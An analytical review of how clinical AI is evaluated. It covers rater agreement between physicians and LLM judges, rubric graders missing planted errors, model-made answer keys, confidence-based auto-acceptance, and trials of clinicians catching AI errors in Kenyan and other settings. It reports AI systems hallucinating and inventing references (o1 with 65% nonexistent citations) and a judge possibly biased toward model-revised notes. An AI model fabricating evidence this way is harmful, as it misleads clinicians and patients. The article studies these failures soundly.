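Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool that warns clinicians of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits to measure the tool's effect on care. The physicians scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. For 1,387 of the visits, two physicians rated the notes independently.

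The researchers trained the physicians by video call, held regular sessions for questions and gave them an example of each score, which three physicians had agreed on. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, later rated the visits using the same instructions. The table gives kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for judgements of whether an error was present.

| | Two physicians | GPT-4.1 and a physician | o3 and a physician |
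|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Diagnosis | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| History | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Investigations | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The study's results imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, so these figures are not explained by the rarity of errors, which can depress kappa. At that error rate, a kappa of 0.22 corresponds to raw agreement of about 61%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

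Korom and colleagues also report a more lenient measure, the share of visits on which the two scores were within one point. It ranged from 66% for investigations to 78% for history. This measure counts scores of 2 and 3 as agreement, even though one physician has found an error and the other has not.

Part of the difficulty is distinguishing a 3 from a 2. A treatment scores 3 if it is reasonable and safe but not the usual first choice, and 2 if it is "somewhat inappropriate", such as an antibiotic that acts on more kinds of bacteria than necessary. The physicians also judged from the notes alone, and 29 of the 108 were from Kenya. Some of the others may have been used to prescribing or testing differently, although the researchers told them what resources the clinics had.

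### Why matching the physicians does not prove a judge right

In a simple model, half of the visits contain a treatment error, and each physician independently gives the right verdict 73.6% of the time. Two physicians then agree on 61% of visits (0.736² + 0.264²), for a kappa of 0.22, as in Nairobi. A judge that was right about every visit would agree with a physician only 73.6% of the time, for a kappa of 0.47. GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.35 would mean, in this model, that it was right about 87% of visits, well above the physicians' 73.6%.

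This is the strongest argument for automated judges, and it may be correct. But the arithmetic would be the same if "right" meant "what most physicians would say". A judge that had learned physicians' usual opinions would agree with them well even where those opinions were mistaken, so a high kappa doesn't show that a judge is correct. For example, if most physicians overlook a certain drug interaction, a judge that also overlooks it will have a higher kappa than one that catches it.

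The tool also appeared more effective in GPT-4.1's ratings, which showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have favoured notes that clinicians had revised to satisfy another OpenAI model. However, a more accurate judge would also produce a larger estimate, because random rating errors shrink the measured difference between two groups. The agreement figures can't show whether the larger effect came from greater accuracy or from bias.

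Anterior's comparison has the same weakness. It found that the AI agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time and that two reviewers agreed with each other 95% of the time. The formulas that correct an error rate for an imperfect judge also have this weakness, because they use the clinicians' verdicts as the truth. If a judge were calibrated against single physicians like those in the model, about a quarter of the reference verdicts would be wrong.

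### More raters, adjudication and clearer criteria

If physicians' mistakes are independent, taking a majority vote removes many of them. In the same model, accuracy rises as follows.

| Physicians per visit | Majority verdict correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 7 | 92% |

Majority voting makes a mistake more likely when most physicians would make it. If 60% of physicians would misjudge a misleading note, a majority vote of three physicians will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven 75%.

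When the aim is to compare error rates between two groups of visits, it is more efficient for each additional physician to read a new visit than one that another physician has already read. Extra raters are more useful for reference answers, because engineers score every later version of a system against those answers, and a wrong one lowers the score of every version that gets the case right.

In adjudication, a third clinician decides the cases on which the first two disagree. The two physicians in the model disagree on 39% of visits, so the third would have a heavy workload. If the third is no more accurate than the others, the final verdict is correct 83% of the time, the same as with a majority vote of three. Even a perfect adjudicator would raise this only to 93%, because the first two physicians are both wrong on 7% of visits and the third never sees those cases. Adjudication is most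 useful for slips, such as an overlooked test result, that the first reader will accept once a colleague points them out.

Clearer criteria help when physicians agree on the facts but differ over what counts as an error. They can't make up for a symptom that nobody recorded. They can also lead reviewers to agree on wrong judgements. For example, reviewers could easily and consistently apply a rule that every antibiotic prescription without a recorded fever is an error, but they would mark many correct prescriptions as wrong.

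A comparison in Rwanda, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, shows why it helps to report agreement separately for each criterion. It covered 524 query-response pairs and 11 criteria. The best automated judge matched clinicians on four criteria at about one seventy-fifth of the cost, but it missed demographic bias, a failure that an average over all 11 could have hidden. Running the judge on more responses would not make up for this failure. Given the difference in cost, a programme could use the judge for those four criteria and clinicians for the other seven.

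### Errors that the grading criteria do not mention

Another way to test a judge is to give it answers that contain a known error. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric grading this way. In rubric grading, a language model checks an answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points. Developers widely use rubrics to score medical AI, and some also train models on the scores.

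The researchers took o3's answers to questions from three medical test sets. Another model inserted one error into each answer and left the rest almost unchanged. There were 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. Software checked the size of each edit, and a further model checked that the error could plausibly affect the patient's care. The usual grader for each test set then scored both versions of each answer.

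| Test set | Pairs of answers | Same score | Original scored higher | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 57.7% | 31.1% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 76.6% | 16.1% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 89.2% | 7.0% | 3.7% |

The last column suggests that some of the score changes were random. If chance raises scores as often as it lowers them, the errors lowered the score in about 20% of HealthBench pairs rather than 31%. The grader for the first two sets was GPT-4.1, which had agreed well with the Nairobi physicians. Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench grading with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 on a similar set of pairs, and an unchanged score was still the most common result.

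Whether the score changed depended on the type of error. When the altered HealthBench answer wrongly told a patient not to seek care urgently, the original scored higher in 73% of pairs. It scored higher in 20% of pairs for wrong doses and 16% for wrong numerical thresholds, such as a blood pressure target. Physicians writing a rubric can foresee that an answer should send someone with chest pain to hospital, but they are much less likely to foresee every number that an answer might get wrong.

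An automated judge can agree closely with clinicians and still miss a dangerous error if the rubric they share doesn't cover it. For example, if no criterion mentions the dose, a physician and a model may tick all the same boxes for an answer that recommends a hundred times the correct dose. They would agree perfectly, but the score would be useless as evidence that the answer was safe.

Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors and the rest medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the pairs. For each pair, two of them judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said yes in 80.3% of reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 81 pairs (69.2%). With so many yes answers, chance alone would produce agreement of about 68%, so kappa for the whole set is only about 0.03.

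Most of the disagreement came from four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, an unsupported extra diagnosis and needless urgency. Reviewers agreed on 36% of pairs with these errors. One pair involved an invented registry study cited for a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought the invented study would not alter the patient's treatment, but a doctor thought it could persuade the patient to consent.

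For the other nine types, reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.29 because 87% of the answers were yes. With 81 pairs, its confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.57. Kappa was about the same for investigations in Nairobi, where raw agreement was much lower. Reviewers were unanimous that wrong doses, wrong thresholds and wrongly telling a patient not to seek urgent care all mattered, though each type had only nine pairs. Despite this agreement, the HealthBench rubrics seldom caught the wrong doses or thresholds, although they usually caught the bad advice about urgency.

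Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added a criterion for each type of error. The grader then caught 90.6% of invented evidence, but it also frequently rejected real studies, especially those published after its training data ended. They also tried looking up each claim on the web. Among 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct, but a clinical team would have to check all of them.

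Inserted errors are not a sample of the errors that models make on their own, so the shares in the table are not miss rates for live use. The method is still valuable because the person running the test knows where the error is and does not need a second rater to find it. A company could test its own judge this way before trusting it to select cases for review.

### Reference verdicts made by models

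Agreement was much higher in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents can audit hospital records. It has 25 audit questions, each applied to 30 patients. One is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The possible verdicts are yes, no, too little data and medically ambiguous.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) produced the reference verdicts by majority vote. They were unanimous on 556 of the 750 cases and split two to one on 183. The other 11 cases, on which all three models differed, went to clinicians.

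Clinicians then reviewed a sample of 75 cases, five of which had no majority verdict. On the other 70, the clinician agreed with the models' verdict 64 times (91%, kappa 0.87). On a separate set of 25 cases, two clinicians agreed with each other 80% of the time (kappa 0.69). As in Nairobi, clinicians agreed with the models' verdict more than with each other.

The review method probably explains part of this. The clinicians read the three models' reports, in random order and without the models' names, and then gave their own verdict without searching the patient's record themselves. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not truly independent". If all three models missed a laboratory result, the clinician had no way to find it. The clinician was also likely to notice when two or three reports reached the same conclusion. In all six disagreements, the clinician sided with the outvoted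 model, and never reached a verdict that no model had proposed.

The questions were also easier to agree on. The kidney question has a numerical rule, which requires the patient's creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times its starting level. Two people with the same test results should therefore reach the same answer. A question such as "Was this treatment appropriate?" has no such rule. The benchmark's designers also chose a balanced mix of likely verdicts, which tends to raise kappa.

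Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributed. To find out, clinicians could audit some of the same records without seeing the reports. Until then, the kappa of 0.87 shows that clinicians seldom object to the models' interpretation of evidence that the models selected, but it is weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct.

Clinicians accepted all 46 of the unanimous verdicts in the sample but only 18 of the 24 split ones, so disagreement between the models was a sign that clinicians might reject a verdict. With only 46 unanimous verdicts sampled, however, clinicians might still reject up to about 6% of all 556, or roughly 35.

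Errors of that size matter when the benchmark is used to rank systems. GPT-5.5 came first with 76.1% of verdicts correct, half a percentage point ahead of Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.5 also helped write the answer key, so its small lead could come from its own interpretations being built into the key.

### Selective acceptance

If a signal can identify the cases that clinicians would dispute, a programme can send only those cases to a person. In selective acceptance, an output skips review when its confidence score is above a threshold. Anterior describes a workflow of this kind but gives no error rate for the decisions that skip review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, from November 2026, reports an error rate for such decisions.

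The researchers used a small language model that a hospital could run on its own computers. In the main tests, the model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis. The system then decided whether to accept it:

1. The same model received the history, examination, test results and scans again, but not its own diagnosis or reasoning.
2. It judged on a five-level scale whether this evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. The score came from the probabilities it gave to the five levels, adjusted for the levels it tended to favour when given no evidence.
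3. On a set of local cases with known diagnoses, the researchers set the threshold so that the top half of scores would pass.
4. They allowed automatic acceptance only if they could be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses were correct.

If the system failed the last step, the model repeated each consultation five times, and the researchers tested whether consistent diagnoses met the target. If those diagnoses also missed the target, every case went to a clinician.

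This table shows the results of a single consultation when half of the cases were accepted and half deferred.

| Cases | Correct overall | Correct among the accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Mixed specialties (274) | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, no scans (181) | 79.0% | 84.6% |

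In the first row, about three of the 275 accepted diagnoses were wrong, an error rate of 1.1% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.2%). The other 85 errors were in the deferred half, where nearly a third of the diagnoses were wrong. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked less well, because more than 60% of its answers were 1.0 or 0.95 and a threshold could not separate those cases.

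The score measures whether there is enough evidence, not whether the model interpreted it correctly. One patient had an inflamed gallbladder with unusual ultrasound findings. The model diagnosed a less serious gallstone problem, but the case passed because its score was high. The model got the diagnosis right in four of five consultations, so repeating the consultation would have corrected this error. For abdominal pain in general, five consultations raised accuracy in the accepted half from 96.7% to 99.0%.

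Repeating the consultation did not bring accuracy up to the target in the mixed-specialty cases. The model often gave a different wrong diagnosis each time, and among cases that completed all five runs, it was right in only 63% of the accepted half. A much larger model reached 86% with a single consultation, which was also below the target. In the liver cancer cases without scans, the model tended to repeat the same mistake. It did well with full records, but this is less impressive than it looks because every accepted case had the more common of the two cancers. Across all 181 cases, a simple search for cancer terms in the scan reports was as accurate as the model.

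The certification step did stop most of these failures. The researchers simulated it 200 times for each group, using a different random set of local cases each time. For the mixed specialties, all cases were deferred to clinicians in every simulation, even with the target lowered to 90%. The same happened in 72% of simulations for liver cancer with full records, but in only 1% for the seven acute conditions.

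A stricter target was much harder to certify. When the researchers raised it from 95% to 98%, more than 85% of simulations deferred every case, even for the acute conditions and abdominal pain. The local set was too small for the higher target. With 300 cases and half of them accepted, the 95% target allows three errors among the 150 accepted diagnoses, while the 98% target allows none.

An automated judge also decided whether each diagnosis matched the reference. For the main results, the judge was the same small model that had made the diagnosis. A larger model checked its verdicts on the seven acute conditions and disagreed on three of 551, so the accepted half could contain between one and four errors instead of three. On the mixed specialties, the two judges disagreed on 10% to 14% of diagnoses, at least twice the 5% error rate that a hospital would be trying to certify.

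## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Most programmes rely on a clinician to stop a bad output before it reaches the patient. Researchers have tested this by counting how many errors in AI outputs clinicians catch. The share ranges from 16% to 82%, partly because some kinds of error are much harder to notice than others. Many of these experiments use planted errors, which largely avoids disagreement between expert raters over what counts as a mistake.

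### Discharge summaries and replies to patients

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department. The analysis covered 117 of the 153 children in the trial. Doctors prepared discharge papers for 59 of them from standard templates, and for the other 58 from drafts by a language model running on site. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the record did not support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%).

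A doctor who has just examined the child will probably notice an invented statement, but may have to check the original shorthand to catch a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because it appears in place of a correct term. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports the same mistake in an AI tool in African primary care. Misread drugs and acronyms made up 14 of 50 hallucinations. In one, the model read "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision.

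Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. By the rule of three, the true rate for the 58 AI-assisted records could still be as high as about 5%. Comparison with the template group shows that the drafts made no difference to how well families understood the instructions, but not whether 27% is a poor catch rate for this kind of error. Yesil does not report how long the doctors spent reviewing.

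Physicians also missed most of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. These ranges probably describe the four drafts separately, in which case five to seven physicians caught each error and about six others edited the draft but left the error in. Even so, 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

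Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. That figure depends heavily on how many errors the researchers planted. A physician who caught 80% of errors would still have a 59% chance of missing at least one if there were four. The catch rate per error, about 25% to 35%, is more informative.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show whether they would have sent fewer dangerous replies if they had written their own. Errors were also unusually common, appearing in four of the 18 drafts. In an earlier test reported by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, 7.1% of GPT-4's drafts could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited. Physicians who see a dangerous draft only once in 14 messages may check less carefully than those in the simulation.

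In the experiment with the lowest catch rate, junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o. Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes for the patient were higher. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites the study, which was published in *npj Digital Medicine*.

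### Wrong advice during diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

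| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the altered cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

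The comparison group had correct advice, so the difference between the groups combines the loss of good advice with the harm of bad advice. It doesn't show that physicians with flawed AI did worse than they would have done alone. Ashoo writes that training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group and could not have measured the effect of training.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites an experiment with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

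Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Each radiologist read cases with correct and wrong suggestions, so differences between readers can't explain the drop. But a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose radiologists' trust.

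### Satisfaction with AI answers

Many evaluations ask physicians whether they like an AI system's answers, assuming they will prefer better ones. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with five physicians at an Israeli hospital. In the first stage, each physician put five real treatment dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a service designed for doctors. In the second, each submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers in a standard format, three from the AI systems and one from a human researcher, without knowing which was which.

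The median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages. This is weak evidence about the effect of blinding, because the stages also differed in who questioned the AI. The physicians did it themselves in the first stage, and trained researchers did it for them in the second. With 75 ratings per stage from only five physicians, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

The ratings were only weakly related to the quality of the references. Ben Shitrit and colleagues report that 65% of o1's references did not exist and that OpenEvidence invented none, but physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. They suggest automation bias as a possible explanation. The physicians may also never have looked the references up, since none of the eight rating questions mentioned them. In the blinded stage, the physicians rated the human answers as more reliable and clearer, although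 the difference in overall scores could have been due to chance.

The researchers did not measure whether the answers were clinically correct, how many errors the physicians noticed, or how long they spent reading. The result is still a reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of accuracy, because physicians can be equally satisfied whether an answer's references are real or mostly invented.

### Sign-off and audit

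A treating clinician who signs off an AI draft can stop an error before it does harm, but is also trying to finish the patient's care, often with other patients waiting. An auditor looks for errors afterwards, ideally in a random sample, with the source record open and enough time to read it. This is usually too late to prevent harm, but it is a much better way to measure how often errors occur. Anterior has some clinicians settle doubtful cases before the insurer gets an answer and others audit a sample of decisions.

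Companies often report how many AI outputs clinicians accept, a figure they get as a by-product of sign-off. This figure is a poor measure of accuracy because it depends on both the AI's errors and the clinicians' ability to notice them. In this invented example, clinicians reject a draft only when they find a real error.

| Drafts with an error | Share of those that clinicians catch | Drafts accepted | Erroneous drafts accepted, per 1,000 |
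|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 97% | 70 |
| 30% | 10% | 97% | 270 |

An AI system with a 97% acceptance rate could be excellent or dangerous, because the rate would also rise if clinicians became tired and caught fewer errors. Edits for style lower the rate without revealing any error. Frequent editing does not show that review is careful. In the discharge trial, doctors edited 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations in place.

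Adoption is even weaker evidence of accuracy. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors at a Dutch academic hospital widely used the draft summaries, but this doesn't establish that the drafts were right. Physician sign-off in Utah's prescription pilot calls for similar caution.

An audit can measure the AI's errors and the clinician's corrections separately if the programme keeps the AI's original draft as well as the signed version. Comparing the draft with the patient's record gives the AI's error rate, and comparing it with the signed version shows which errors the clinician removed. Yesil recommends this kind of comparison to find persistent faults such as wrong abbreviations.

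### What correcting drafts costs

Even a clinician who catches every error in an AI draft may save little time. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural US hospital system. They set aside 144,000 as training data and evaluated the drafts on 700 cases. In 300 cases, they compared the drafts with the reply a clinician had actually sent. In the other 400, they compared them with the reply clinicians wrote as their ideal, and 100 of those cases used partly synthetic messages.

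An automated judge compared each AI draft with the clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. On the 100 synthetic messages, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20% of its draft matched the clinician's reply. The score combining these two measures was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

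A different clinician's reply, used as a draft, scored only 0.24, so much of the mismatch must come from clinicians' different habits and judgements rather than AI error. Some of the rest is more worrying, because without special guidance the smaller models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's account of the research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Correcting a draft like that takes as much thought as writing the reply from scratch.

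Dartmouth also says that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing, but the study did not time anyone editing a draft. Tim Burdick, a co-author and family doctor, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live trials used the drafts infrequently and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

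### When clinicians do better with AI

AI drafts can still help clinicians. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean comparison in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, with and without AI drafts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI-assisted notes scored higher for correctness (4.38 against 4.20), completeness (4.23 against 4.03) and clinical usefulness (4.17 against 3.85). The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. The AI drafts scored higher for completeness before the physicians edited them (4.34), so the edits sometimes removed material that raters valued.

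The evidence on diagnosis is less consistent. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to use GPT-4 or conventional resources alone. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning or save time (a median of 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without), although the model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 produced a modest improvement.

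In Goh and colleagues' trial, the physicians seem to have relied too little on good advice, the reverse of automation bias. Medical Economics cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. A programme that measures only how often clinicians accept wrong outputs will miss the harm they do by overruling correct ones.

In live care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would have been almost the same if a few physicians had each accepted one wrong suggestion.

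AI advice can improve clinicians' overall accuracy despite automation bias. Suppose clinicians working alone are right in 75% of cases, and that this rises to 90% with correct AI advice and falls to 50% with wrong advice. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, their overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50%, or 88%. They would do better without the AI only if it were right in less than 62.5% of cases. But in the 5% of cases where it is wrong, patients are worse off than if their clinician had not seen the advice, and the overall figure does not show this.

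### Ways to improve review

Warning clinicians about particular answers has the best experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

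The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than naturally occurring ones, because models sometimes make the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could make a physician less careful than having no light.

Another option is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has formed an opinion. The test at Mass General Brigham gives a reason to try it, because replies that physicians edited resembled the AI's drafts more closely than the replies they wrote themselves. However, none of the experiments on planted errors compared hiding the answer with showing it immediately. Treating clinicians who write first would also lose most of the time that a draft saves. Hiding the answer suits auditors better, since they could judge a small random sample from the record alone before seeing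 what the AI decided. Alert systems that check a plan the clinician has already written, such as the one in the Nairobi clinics, already follow this order.

Showing the source passage beside each statement should make checking quicker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which indirectly supports this idea. But the same review finds that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Seeing the passage would help a doctor notice a wrongly expanded abbreviation. It would help less in Anterior's MRI example, where the scan was in the record but the AI had misread the question, or when the AI left something out, because no passage would be shown for the missing information.

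Seeding measures how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among real outputs. Suppose reviewers find 12 real errors in 1,000 decisions and catch 30 of 50 planted ones. Their catch rate is 60%, so the true number of errors is probably about 20. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone makes anything from 17 to 26 plausible.

This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. In the discharge trial, doctors corrected six wrong abbreviations. Dividing six by their 82% catch rate for unsupported statements would give a total of about seven, but there were 22. A programme therefore needs a separate catch rate for each important type of error, and enough planted examples of each to estimate it. Planting errors is also safer in an audit than at sign-off, where someone has to make sure that any planted error the clinician misses never reaches the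 patient.

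## Studies in live care: the AI Consult tool in Kenyan clinics

Experiments with planted errors show how clinicians handle bad output, but not whether an AI tool improves patient outcomes. AI Consult, the warning system in Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, is one of the few clinical AI tools that researchers have followed from a small internal audit to a randomised trial. Physicians who rated clinicians' notes found fewer errors when the clinicians had the tool, but neither of the two large comparisons found a significant difference in patient outcomes.

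### How the tool works

Penda's 16 clinics handle about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship instead of a doctor's degree. The officer types notes into an electronic record. Each time the officer leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

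- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can then change the plan or keep it, and any change triggers a new check. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of an officer who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The tool flagged that the diagnosis did not cover the anaemia, and the officer added it.

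Much of the design work went into deciding when the tool should interrupt clinicians. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early prompts raised red alerts for missing patient history that officers at Penda would not normally collect. Penda relaxed that threshold because clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them, so a red alert partly reflects what Penda thought was worth an interruption.

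### An audit of 100 cases

The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases and scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). According to Korom and colleagues, 64 responses scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and one case had too few notes to assess. The team found no harmful advice, which gave Penda confidence to develop the tool further.

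By the rule of three, 99 clean cases are compatible with a harm rate of up to 3%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a panel of Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 uses of the same version. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, 37 of them (2.5% of all responses) of major concern. If the true rate in the audit had been 7.8%, the probability of finding no harmful advice in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. At a rate of 2.5%, the probability would have been 8%, so the audit could easily have been too small to reveal the major problems.

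The panel's figure may be too high. One evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later audit found that many were judgement calls. Most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already entered. This also makes the study's most alarming result harder to interpret. The officers' final notes reflected 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), while the tool reduced the risk in only 118 of the 547 records that started with a safety concern (22%). But an officer who had already chosen the wrong drug and kept it after the model endorsed it could count as having followed harmful advice.

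Officers used the button in 46.8% of consultations during the months the panel studied. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that officers didn't always have time to read the text and often felt they didn't need it. In January 2025 Penda introduced the second version, which checks every visit automatically.

### Shadow mode and visits "left in red"

In shadow mode, the model processes the notes and the software logs its responses without showing them to the clinician. Penda gave the second version to half of its officers and ran it in shadow mode for the rest, which let Penda count the alerts that the comparison group would have seen.

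A fever surveillance programme in Uganda has used the same approach. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* explains that village health workers first assessed cases without seeing the AI's interpretation, so their agreement with it could not come from deference. The programme has not published the agreement percentage or the number of cases. Its next phase will test how people behave once they see the output, which shadow mode can't show.

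Penda's main monitoring measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the tool's last response in at least one category was red. If the officer fixed the problem, the next check usually returned yellow or green and the visit no longer counted as left in red.

During the induction period (30 January to the end of February 2025), the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the visible alerts were hardly changing the notes. Officers often ignored them, and the software had slowed down because so many clinics were calling the model at once. Testing before launch had not exposed this fault. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda also coached officers individually and told them their left-in-red rates and how they ranked among colleagues. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

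The share of visits that began with a red alert also fell among officers with the tool, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The officers may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Ranking staff on this measure increases the temptation to write notes that avoid alerts.

The physicians' ratings provide a partial check on the colours. This table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour in that category.

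| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

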